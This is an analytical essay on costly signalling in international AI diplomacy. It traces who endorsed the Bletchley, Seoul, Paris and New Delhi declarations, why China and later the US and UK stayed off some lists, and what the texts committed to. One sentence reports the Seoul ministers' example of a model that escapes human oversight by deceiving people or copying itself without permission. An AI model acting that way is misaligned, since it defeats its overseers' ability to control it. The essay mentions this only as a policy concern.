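*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) divides costly signals into two kinds. A leader who sinks costs spends money at once that he can't recover, as when he mobilises troops. A leader who ties his hands suffers only if he backs down later, usually because he has made a public promise that voters would punish him for breaking.

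In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. But Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that this result doesn't hold in a later model by Branislav Slantchev, in which mobilising troops costs money and also improves the chance of winning.

Even an expensive signal is informative only if sending it is easier for the kind of sender that wants to stand out, a general condition stated in *Costly Signaling in Autocracy* (2021), an article about dictators' shows of force. Flying a president and 40 officials to a summit is expensive, but it costs an unwilling government just as much as a willing one. A promise to open AI laboratories to inspectors reveals more because it is riskier for a government with something to hide.

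Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Besides Fearon's two kinds of signal, they used two more from earlier research. Installment costs arise in the future, such as the cost of continually accounting for the AI chips in data centres. Reducible costs, such as investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret, come at the start, but the sender can recover some of them later depending on what it does.

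The CSET report counts public AI policy statements and votes in multilateral bodies as ways to tie hands, which is a form of costly signaling. By the report's definition, a summit signature is a costly signal only if the government would suffer politically, reputationally or financially if it backed down. A government that had promised to test every model above a certain size before release would visibly break its word if it let one through untested. The Seoul ministers' promises were too vague for anyone to spot a breach so easily.

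The report also warns that a signal can harm its sender more than intended. When the United States presents its AI policy as a defence of democracy, for example, it may alienate partners that don't share democratic values and invite accusations of hypocrisy.

### Replies to the sceptic

One reply is that governments care about their reputations. If a state signs a declaration and then blocks everything in it, other states may trust it less in the next negotiation.

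Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how far the risk to a state's reputation could make a much larger promise believable, such as a promise by the United States not to use very powerful AI to threaten its rivals' survival. States usually hold each other to account because they will have to deal with each other again, but a country with an overwhelming technological lead might no longer care what the others think. An aggressive government could also promise restraint, wait until it had the lead and then break its word. Reputation should work better for modest promises between states that expect to need each other, such as an agreement to exchange test results.

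A state can also make it easier for its opponent to abandon a public position by making a counterthreat, offering reassurance or appealing to norms, as Quek found in the experiments in *Untying Hands*. A government that wants a rival to drop an awkward pledge could therefore offer the rival a respectable excuse for doing so.

Another reply is that audiences at home can hold a government to what it signed. An opposition politician or campaign group can quote the declaration and ask why the testing institute has lost half its budget. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025), who concluded that audience costs can make reassurances credible. But they doubt that Americans would turn against a president who broke his word to a rival power, especially if the country seemed to gain. Voters have more reason to object if the broken promise was to protect them, for example by testing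 AI models for dangerous capabilities, though campaigners will still find little to quote if the text is vague.

A new government may also feel little obligation to keep its predecessor's promises. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. Most theories of signalling assume that a state's underlying intentions stay the same, but leaders lose office and sometimes change their minds. The United States endorsed the Seoul texts in May 2024 and declined to sign the Paris statement nine months later, under a different president. The earlier signatures were poor evidence of the new administration's intentions, even if they accurately reflected those of the previous one.

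The reply that depends least on punishment is that signing creates work for officials, who have to attend the follow-up meetings. A ministry that has just endorsed joint research may also find it easier to ask for staff. Patell and Guest make a similar argument about diplomacy in general. They describe private assurances as cheap talk, but argue that diplomacy provides the forums and relationships through which states can negotiate costlier commitments. Regular meetings can also show whether a new government still holds its predecessor's position. If this is right, a signature can matter even when it reveals nothing on the day, because other states learn about the signatory later from whether it sends competent people and pays for them. An unwilling government can stop doing so at any point.

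In *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States*, Trager suggests another way free statements can matter in disputes involving more than two states. If a third state publicly supports a weaker partner, the partner may take bigger risks. This makes the statement credible, because a state that didn't mean it would have reason to avoid emboldening its partner. A major AI power's endorsement of a declaration might work similarly if smaller countries responded by starting expensive testing programmes that depended on that power's help. If they did nothing in response, the endorsement would have no such effect.

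Research on how officials read signals gives the sceptic some support. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) used more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63 and found that material actions shaped leaders' perceptions more than diplomatic communication did, partly because leaders receive so many messages that they struggle to pick out the ones that matter. Private messages, which supposedly require no sacrifice from the sender, were also more precise than public statements. So although a public list of signatories is better for creating common knowledge, a government might be able to explain its intentions more exactly in a private letter.

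Different officials may also draw different conclusions from the same signal. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament, the Knesset. Sunk costs and tied hands both affected how resolved the politicians thought a state was. But how credible they found the signals varied a lot with their general views on foreign policy, not with their military or political experience. Both studies concern resolve in a conflict. A state can show resolve by moving troops, but no comparable act shows as easily that it is willing to cooperate on AI.

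### The trade-off between breadth and content

Martin's model shows why it matters what a state gives up by joining an institution. One state decides whether to join, a second decides whether to cooperate with it, and the first then either cooperates or breaks its word. If joining is free, reliable and unreliable states both join, so the second state learns nothing. The second state cooperates only if *p* > *d*/(*b* + *d*), where *p* is the chance that the first is reliable, *b* is the second state's gain from cooperation and *d* is its loss if the first breaks its word. If the gain is 2 and the loss is 3, the second state needs to be more than 60% confident that the first is reliable. In the example of 200 states, a signature that raised its confidence from 50% to 54% wouldn't change its decision.

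Suppose now that joining imposes a burden on a state. Before subtracting that burden, a reliable state would gain 5 from cooperation, and an unreliable one would gain 3, after any penalty, by joining and then breaking its word. If the burden is 4, only reliable states join, and the second state can safely cooperate with them. If it is 6, no state joins. If it is 1, unreliable states join too, at least some of the time. Martin concludes that the burden has to be in a fairly narrow range to be useful.

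Signing a declaration requires no entrance fee, but a specific commitment can act like one if unwilling governments find it harder to accept than willing ones do. The table applies different signing rates, again illustrative, to the 200 states from the earlier example. The last two columns give the estimated chance that a state is willing to join binding governance.

| Text | Willing states that sign | Unwilling states that sign | Total signatories | Estimate after a signature | Estimate after a refusal |
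|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 20% | 1% | 21 | 95% | 45% |
| Moderate | 70% | 20% | 90 | 78% | 27% |
| Diluted | 95% | 80% | 175 | 54% | 20% |
| Acceptable to all | 100% | 100% | 200 | 50% | – |

Replacing the moderate text with the diluted one nearly doubles the number of signatories by adding 25 willing states and 60 unwilling ones, so each signature is much weaker evidence that a state is willing. With the demanding text, the 21 signatories are almost certainly willing, but 80 of the 179 states that refuse are willing too, so an observer can learn little from a refusal.

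Hosts may still have good reasons to prefer a long list of signatories. A widely endorsed text can provide common vocabulary, and poorer countries that never attend smaller meetings get a place in the discussion. A long list could also persuade governments that join only after many others have. But governments that ask why so many others signed will discount the list if signing required nothing of them.

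Broadening a text doesn't always make it easier to sign, either. A host may add a paragraph on development to attract one group of countries and another on regulation to attract a second, but each addition may give some other government a new objection. More of the refusals then come from states that would have accepted binding rules on AI safety, so a refusal also becomes weaker evidence that a state opposes such rules.

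## Who signed and who stayed out at Bletchley and Seoul

The governments that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration agreed on little beyond a description of the danger from "frontier" AI. In the UK government's published text, this term mainly means general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones of November 2023. Someone might deliberately misuse such a model, or it might act against its makers' intentions in ways they could not control. The governments were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They called work on these risks urgent, partly because the technology was changing quickly and unpredictably.

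The commitments are much looser. The governments planned to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop safety policies in their own countries, "recognising our approaches may differ". They only "encourage" AI companies to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. This wording let governments with very different views on regulation endorse the declaration without giving anything up. Britain wanted light regulation, while the EU was close to finishing its AI Act, a law with binding rules for developers. Vera Jourova, a vice-president of the European Commission, said she had come to Bletchley to promote that law, according to a Reuters analysis in the New Straits Times (2023).

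The list names 28 countries and the EU in alphabetical order. A closing note explains that "countries" includes international organisations. China appears between Chile and the European Union, with no sign of how contentious its invitation had been.

### Why Britain invited China

Some of the objections came from Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's own party. His predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote to ask him to reconsider the invitation to China, according to *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), from the London think tank Chatham House. She wanted Britain to work with its allies rather than with "those seeking to subvert freedom and democracy". The government's own foreign policy review had called China an "epoch-defining" challenge, and Britain had already kept the Chinese company Huawei out of its 5G network.

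Sunak answered that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), says his team also thought any agreement would mean far less without China's support.

China accepted the invitation, but two days before the summit Chatham House still thought it might withdraw. The United States had recently tightened its controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the next day President Xi Jinping presented a Chinese initiative on global AI governance that opposed barriers and "unilateral coercive measures".

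These doubts made China's eventual endorsement more informative than a routine one, but it still had more than one possible motive. China may have been worried about frontier AI, or it may have wanted a place in discussions about a technology that the United States was trying to keep from it. China's delegate, vice-minister of science and technology Wu Zhaohui, gave some support to both interpretations. He called for countries to work together against the unintended harms of frontier models, but he told delegates that all countries had an equal right to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size and scale".

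### China and the United States on one list

Representatives of the United States, Britain, the EU and China stood together on stage at Bletchley. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) describes this as a diplomatic coup for Britain, and British officials celebrated China's signature as a success. Hall and Ray (2023) observed in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* that most headlines also focused on this, because China, the EU and the United States seemed to agree on very little else.

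The list may also have drawn more attention because so few leaders came. President Joe Biden did not attend, and Italy's Giorgia Meloni was the only leader from the Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies to join Sunak.

Ritchie and colleagues call the declaration a landmark, the first joint commitment on global AI risk signed by all the leading AI nations. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, called it a jumble of platitudes and pointed out that all 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, had adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. The complaint about platitudes is harder to answer than the comparison with UNESCO, whose recommendation did not include both of the main AI powers because the United States was not a member at the time.

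China also played a smaller part in the summit than the pictures from the stage suggested. On 2 November a narrower group of governments met AI companies to discuss testing new models. Wu's ministry said that he joined a ministerial round-table that day, and Hall and Ray place him at closed-door meetings of government leaders, but he took no part in the public events. The statement from the testing session, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and Britain, but not China. These governments planned to work towards common testing methods and to share their results where it was safe. So by the second day of the first summit, the United States and its partners had already issued a text without China, on a more practical subject than the declaration's general warnings.

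### The American safety institute

On 1 November Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, told the summit that the United States would set up its own AI safety institute. Sunak had announced a British one a week earlier and called it the world's first. Meanwhile, Vice-President Kamala Harris gave a speech on AI elsewhere in London. She stressed short-term risks, while the summit was mainly about catastrophic ones.

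Some observers thought the United States was competing with its host. Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the Americans had "definitely cut across the summit". He called the timing insensitive because Sunak was trying to show that Britain was in the lead. But a British official said Washington had told London about its plans months before and the announcement was meant to coincide with the summit. Sunak publicly welcomed the new institute, saying the Americans expected to work closely with Britain.

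The officials had an interest in denying a quarrel, but they were in the best position to know whether Washington had warned London. Both accounts could be true, because a government can tell a partner about its plans and still want control of its own testing. Raimondo told the summit that countries had to look for global solutions together but that "we will compete as nations".

Other governments probably learned more about American intentions from the institute than from the signature, because setting up an institute costs more than signing a declaration. The plan suggested that Washington took testing seriously but wanted to do it under its own authority. The plan still left room for cooperation. Hall and Ray reported that the US standards agency, which was already developing standards for identifying and reducing AI risks, would liaise with the British government's AI taskforce.

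### Three documents from Seoul

Six months later, the Seoul summit produced a leaders' declaration, a ministers' statement and a set of promises by companies within two days. People often confuse them, so the table compares them with the two texts from Bletchley.

| Text | Date | Who is on the list | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | On the list |
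| Bletchley statement on safety testing | 2 November 2023 | 10 countries, the EU and AI companies | Not on the list |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Not on the list, and not invited to the session |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | One Chinese company among the first 16 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Attended, but not on the list |

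The same ten countries and the EU backed both the Bletchley statement on testing and the Seoul Declaration. In the Seoul text, their leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals and supported creating more AI safety institutes. According to the Australian government's copy, they also backed a G7 code of conduct for AI developers and called for cooperation "to protect and promote democratic values". The Bletchley Declaration contains neither point, and both would have been awkward for China.

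The declaration's annex on AI safety science may have mattered more. Japan, South Korea and Canada had by then announced their own AI safety institutes, and the EU planned to use its AI Office for the same purpose. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts the agreement to link these bodies in a network among the summit's substantive results.

The leaders met online for less than two hours, and some of those listed barely took part. The Japanese prime minister sent a video message. Australia joined "only in the outcome document", according to *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, so a country could be a signatory without attending.

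The ministers met in person the next day. They agreed to work on thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which a frontier model would be severely dangerous without safeguards. Their examples included a model that could meaningfully help a terrorist group obtain chemical or biological weapons, and one that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France. The agreement was more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, but the ministers did not promise to adopt any threshold.

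Compared with Bletchley, the ministers' list gained Mexico and New Zealand and lost Brazil, China and Ireland. Not every difference reflects a change of policy. Brazil was still considering its invitation in late April because it was hosting a G20 event the same week, according to *Second global AI safety summit faces thorny questions, less crowd* (2024), a Reuters report in Daily Sabah. The Canadian and Dutch governments told Reuters that they would not attend, but both are on the ministers' list. New Zealand endorsed the ministers' statement five months before it joined the Bletchley Declaration.

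### What the companies promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May, but only companies and similar organisations made them. Nine of the first 16 were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. The British government added more organisations on 7 February 2025, according to the update log of its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The total reached 20, including some Chinese organisations.

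Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the time of the French summit. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in full in AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents, requires companies to assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. They must also set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable", explain how they will stay below them and say what they will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, they must not develop or deploy the model at all.

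The companies also agreed to assign responsibility and resources for this work within their organisations and to report publicly on how they carried it out. They may withhold details that would increase the risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, but should still share these with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

Outsiders can check these promises more easily than the ministers' plans, because they can see whether each company published its framework by the deadline. But each company sets its own thresholds, so one that sets them very high could keep its promise without ever restricting itself. The text also lets companies change their approach as long as they explain why.

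Zhipu's signature was the closest China came to signing at Seoul. In the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, spoke of a "crucial responsibility" to ensure AI safety. But a company cannot commit its government, so others could infer at most that Beijing had not stopped Zhipu from signing.

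### China at the ministers' meeting

China's absence from the Seoul leaders' declaration was consistent with Bletchley, where it had not been on the leaders' list either. CSIS reported that the Seoul organisers followed the same invitation list and invited China only to the ministerial meeting. South Korean officials also said that the hosts had not invited China to the leaders' session, according to *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (Nam, 2024). But the Associated Press report in Michigan Public's *World leaders seek unity on AI at virtual summit* (2024) says that China "doesn't plan to participate", which sounds like China's own choice.

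The ministers' statement contrasts most with Bletchley, because China attended the meeting but did not endorse the text. The British government's closing press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, mentions China's government only in its notes to editors. These describe China as having "participated in-person" and "engaged in today's discussions", but do not mention that it did not sign or explain why.

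The text gives only hints about why China did not sign. It doesn't repeat the leaders' phrase about democratic values, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates both endorsed it, so it was not a statement by democracies alone. China had also accepted references to human rights at Bletchley. It may have found the new passages on thresholds and outside testing harder to accept. It may instead have objected to the procedure, since the ministers presented their work as carrying out priorities that the leaders had discussed the day before, in a session without China. Or its delegation may have lacked the authority to sign. An objection to outside testing would matter far more for later cooperation than a lack of authority.

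China is not on the list of signatories to the Seoul ministerial statement, although Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* states that Chinese representatives signed "ministerial and business statements". The mistake is understandable, because the summit also produced two company agreements, the Seoul AI Business Pledge by 14 companies and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Zhipu had signed.

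### Why China's absence drew little notice

*Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI* (Landi, 2024), a British press report on the close of the Seoul summit, devoted one sentence to China's missing signature. Trivium China, a specialist newsletter, put it in a headline, *China holds back at Seoul AI summit* (2024). But the absence drew far less notice than the American and British refusals to sign in Paris nine months later.

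One reason is that the Seoul summit was smaller. At Bletchley, Wu had stood on stage with Raimondo. In Seoul, the leaders met by video without China, so its absence was less visible, and the ministers' meeting was lower-level. The organisers had always called it a "mini summit". In April, Reuters reported that several important guests had declined and that the EU's three main technology officials would stay away. CSIS later confirmed that attendance was down and news coverage "a bit lower".

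The hosts also drew attention elsewhere. In their press release on the companies' commitments, they mentioned China near the top and described the 16 firms as including representation from "the world's two biggest AI powers". A busy reporter could have concluded that China had agreed. The next day's release led with the 27 countries that had agreed, and no Chinese leader had given a speech opposing the text, which might have competed for coverage.

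Expectations probably also mattered. China's signature in 2023 was news because many people had doubted that China would come. Few would have been shocked when it stayed out of a text that came mostly from the United States and its partners. The British and American refusals in Paris were much more surprising, because Britain had started the summits and the United States had endorsed both government texts at Seoul.

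Journalists did cover a later Chinese refusal. In September 2024, at another summit in Seoul, China declined to endorse a blueprint on military AI, although it had endorsed a more modest "call to action" in The Hague the year before. The German broadcaster DW reported this under the headline *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*. As in May, China had joined the first text in a series and stayed out of the second, so its behaviour alone can't explain the difference in coverage. Journalists may find weapons more newsworthy. The May summit combined a low profile, favourable presentation by the hosts and modest expectations, and it is impossible to tell from one case which of these mattered most.

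Press coverage is also a poor guide to what other governments concluded. Officials who spent the day in meetings with the Chinese delegation knew without press coverage that it hadn't signed, and some may have known why. They may have lowered their expectations of China or decided that nothing had changed. Officials normally keep such judgements to internal reports, and the lists record only who endorsed which words and when.

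The lack of publicity may still have had an effect. Each government could see that China was missing from the ministers' list, but with so little public discussion, it had less reason to assume that the others thought this was important. In Chwe's terms, the absence was closer to a private message than to a public ceremony. If so, it changed what governments expected of one another less than the same decision would have in front of the world's press.

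China's absence did not mean it was leaving the summits. Ritchie and colleagues note that it did not rule out taking part in future, and it signed the next declaration, in Paris.

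## The refusals in Paris and the return in New Delhi

China returned to the list of signatories in Paris in February 2025, which also included India, Japan and every EU member. The United States and Britain did not sign, although they had endorsed both of the government texts from Seoul nine months earlier. A year later, in New Delhi, both endorsed the next declaration. This is the closest the series comes to an experiment on refusing, because two prominent governments left the list and returned while most others stayed on it throughout.

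### What the Paris statement contained

The Paris statement is mostly about who benefits from AI. In the copy from the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories list six priorities: wider access to AI, openness and ethics, innovation without too much market concentration, good effects on jobs, sustainability, and better coordination of international governance. They also reaffirm a commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the United Nations (UN) General Assembly had called for, and an international scientific panel.

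The most tangible item is the platform and incubator for public-interest AI on which Italy had reserved judgement. The French-language release from the Élysée (President Emmanuel Macron's office), *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), names nine founding members in a footnote: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. The other 49 countries on the list welcomed the platform but did not found it.

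At Bletchley, governments had described the dangers of frontier models at length and planned their joint work around them. The Paris statement has no such passage and doesn't contain the words "frontier" or "catastrophic". The only risk the signatories promise to keep addressing is the one to "information integrity", roughly the risk that false or misleading content will spread. They praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and note the voluntary commitments from those meetings. The ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals on thresholds for dangerous capabilities ready by the French summit, but the statement doesn't mention thresholds.

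France had chosen this change of subject. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, Macron wanted to convey optimism about AI and hold a much bigger event. Britain had limited Bletchley to 100 people from about 30 countries, while France brought in more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries. The larger group made it harder to agree on a text. People worried about frontier AI mostly met at side events. The first International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio coordinated, had come out a week earlier, so they had new material to discuss.

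Some critics of Bletchley were pleased by the move away from talk of existential threats. *The Paris AI Summit*, an Oxford commentary by Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, welcomed it but still considered the summit a missed opportunity for governance. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, urged countries not to sign the statement because it was vague and unambitious. A government could therefore have declined to sign because it wanted stronger safety commitments, though most people did not interpret the American refusal that way.

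### Vance's speech

Vice-President JD Vance presented the American position on 11 February, in his first speech abroad since taking office. According to the Spectator's transcript, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*, he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He compared AI to the steam engine and warned that excessive regulation could kill it (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*).

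*UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, a report in The Times, sets out Vance's four principles. American AI should remain the "gold standard", governments should not over-regulate the industry, AI should be free of ideological bias, and nobody should turn American AI into a tool of authoritarian censorship. Many of his complaints were about European law. He criticised the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, for its rules on removing content, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, for burdening small firms with legal costs and the threat of large fines. He also said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

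Vance also targeted China. He warned that working with authoritarian regimes "never pays off in the long term" as the Chinese vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, sat a few yards away, according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*, reprinted from the Guardian.

But he didn't reject international rules altogether. The Washington Times (2025) quotes him as wanting to "partner with all of you" and says he called for international regulatory regimes that foster AI rather than strangle it. He then left. DW reported that he missed Macron's closing address, and he also missed the group photograph. In this case, at least, his absence from the photograph matched his country's absence from the list of signatories.

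The speech did not explain why the United States hadn't signed. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* noted afterwards that Washington had still not issued a statement about its decision, so the reported reasons come from people who followed the negotiations. The Times reported that the Americans had pushed to remove the language about "inclusive and sustainable" AI. CSIS reported similar objections to the text's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to diversity and the environment.

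These objections only loosely match the speech. The statement contains no rule that would restrict an American company, and the EU laws that Vance attacked apply whether or not anyone signs it. On safety, he and Macron were closer than the refusal suggests, since CSIS thought the Trump administration clearly agreed with Macron's decision to play down risks. Because the statement barely mentioned catastrophic risks, the refusal to sign it revealed little about whether Washington would still cooperate on them, and anyone who wanted to know had to go by the speech.

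### Downing Street's reasons

Neither the United States nor Britain explained at first why it had not signed, as Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that day. When Reuters asked why Britain had not signed, Prime Minister Keir Starmer's spokesperson said that discussions were continuing and that Britain would only sign initiatives in its national interest.

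The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes a later, fuller answer from a government spokesperson, who "agreed with much" of the declaration but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The spokesperson pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. A Downing Street spokesperson also denied that Britain was following Washington, telling the BBC, "This isn't about the US." Another answer, reported by the Irish Examiner, was that London was "not aware of the US reasons or position".

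Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. The complaint about governance is odd, because the Bletchley Declaration was also vague about who would do what, and Britain had been proud of it. The complaint about security is easier to understand. The Bletchley Declaration singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern, and the Paris statement mentions neither. CSIS reported that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the summit. Renaming an institute takes little effort, but the government had probably been planning the change for some time, which suggests that it did not invent its interest in security to excuse the refusal.

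The evidence is mixed on whether Britain was following the United States. Britain signed a text on sustainability even though the Americans had reportedly objected to "sustainable", among other words. In the same week, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said Britain would not soften its online safety rules to appease Washington and would go ahead with compulsory AI testing that involved American companies.

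President Donald Trump had just decided to impose tariffs on steel and aluminium, and Britain was trying to stay on good terms with him. Tim Flagg of UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed Britain's refusal to sign partly because it kept open "opportunities to work closely with our US partners". The Times concluded that Downing Street appeared to have sided with Washington.

The claim that the British government was unaware of the American position is hard to take literally. If American negotiators were pressing for changes to the text, British officials working on the same text would probably have noticed. The spokesperson may only have meant that the United States hadn't formally explained its decision. Nobody outside the British government can know whether Britain would have signed if the United States had.

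### How people reacted

The best-known warning came from Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. In its press release *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), its head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, said the government risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" as a world leader in safe and trustworthy AI. Most of the press release concerns misinformation and gaps in British policy. Although the warning sounds like a prediction about how other countries would see Britain, Dudfield did not point to any government that had begun to trust Britain less.

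At UKAI, Flagg questioned how to balance environmental responsibility with the industry's growing need for energy. Its director, the former digital minister Matt Warman, thought Britain was right to seek American investment but said the failure to agree on wording was probably "a sign of further disagreements to come".

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" to prepare for AI's dangers. Fei-Fei Li, a pioneer of machine learning, praised Vance's speech as the most forceful she had heard from a political leader on AI's opportunities. The Wire reported that Narendra Modi, India's prime minister and the summit's co-host, had called for "governance and standards" to manage the risks, and it contrasted his call with the two refusals.

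The reaction most relevant to what governments expect of each other was less public. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for the summits to end and concentrating on existing work, such as the UN's. However, they were disappointed by the lack of tangible results, which would have been a reason to give up on the summits even if everyone had signed.

### Whether other governments followed

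If the two refusals had spread, other governments that endorsed earlier declarations should also have stayed off the Paris list. The table compares the 28 countries on the UK government's original Bletchley list with the 58 on the Paris list and the 87 on the New Delhi list, which comes from the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

| On the Bletchley list in 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
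|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes |
| Israel | No | Yes |
| Philippines | No | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | No | Yes |
| Türkiye | No | No |
| Nigeria | Yes | No |
| The other 21 countries | Yes | Yes |

Six countries that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration did not sign in Paris. New Zealand, which joined the Bletchley Declaration late, did sign. So did 35 countries that had not endorsed the Bletchley text, including 21 EU members previously listed only through the EU.

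Besides the United States and Britain, the Bletchley countries missing from the Paris list are Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. All four had also endorsed the ministers' statement in Seoul, so their absence was new. They may have been following the American and British refusals, but some countries drop off every list. Three of the 28 Bletchley countries (11%) were missing from the ministers' list in Seoul. Seven of the 58 Paris signatories (12%) are missing from the Belgrade embassy's copy of the New Delhi list, although hardly any government could have objected to that text. Those seven are Djibouti, Monaco, Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay and the Vatican. At these rates, about three of the 26 Bletchley countries other than the United States and Britain would have been missing in Paris anyway, compared with the four that were.

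Most of America's closest partners signed the Paris statement. Ten countries had backed the leaders' declaration in Seoul, and all of them except the United States and Britain signed in Paris. Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea were among the signatories. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) described the statement as building on the Bletchley and Seoul declarations.

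The best evidence that some countries were taking their lead from Washington is the return of Israel, the Philippines and Saudi Arabia in New Delhi. All three have close security ties with the United States, and they left and came back when it did. But Australia and Japan, which depend on the United States at least as much, did not, which would be strange if the other three were following it. The New Delhi list was also 50% longer than the Paris list, so it included many countries that had been absent the year before.

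Late signatures may have reduced the number of dropouts. The Élysée said on 11 February that more countries might sign within hours, and Climate Action later counted 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, with Britain and the United States still absent. If that count is right, three countries joined after the Élysée's first list. If all three were among the four quiet absentees, only three of the 28 Bletchley countries did not sign the Paris declaration. The count rose after the refusals became public, so there was no wave of withdrawals.

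### Why Paris was a weak test of contagion

Other governments had very little time to react to the refusals, because the news of them came out together with everyone else's decisions. France published the text on 11 February while Vance was speaking, according to The Times, and the Élysée's release of the same date already lists the 58 countries.

Most of those decisions had been made earlier. The EU's member states had approved the text for the EU by the evening of 6 February. The next day, the Council of the European Union's note *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) circulated the version for adoption in Paris, with only a small change to the title. The 27 member states make up nearly half of the Paris list, and any of them would have found it awkward to refuse a text it had just approved in Brussels.

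A government already listed as a signatory on 11 February could have reacted to the refusals only by publicly withdrawing its name, which would have offended France far more than quietly not signing. Undecided governments could react more easily, but there were probably few of them.

Some officials may have learned the American position earlier, from the Americans' proposed changes. Contagion could then have started during the negotiations, before there was a list of signatories. But it would have resulted from private information rather than a public refusal. It would also have looked like ordinary turnover, since either would leave a few names missing without explanation.

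In threshold models, a surprise refusal is more likely to affect the next summit than the current one. The New Delhi summit could have been a better test of these models if the United States and Britain had stayed away, or had at least let others believe they would refuse again, but both endorsed the declaration.

### What governments endorsed in New Delhi

India published the New Delhi Declaration on 21 February 2026. Two or three days earlier, its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had said he expected at least 70 signatories, according to TIME. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had signed. Later endorsements raised the number of countries to 90.

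The governments that endorsed the text include the United States, Britain and China, but also Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Cuba. The text required nothing of them, which is why governments with so little in common could all endorse it.

Counting a few words in the three declarations shows how much the subject had changed. The figures leave out titles and lists of names.

| Word | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
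|---|---|---|---|
| "Risk" or "risks" | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| "Safety" | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| "Governance" | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| "Inclusive" | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| "Sustainable" | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| "Voluntary" | 0 | 1 | 10 |

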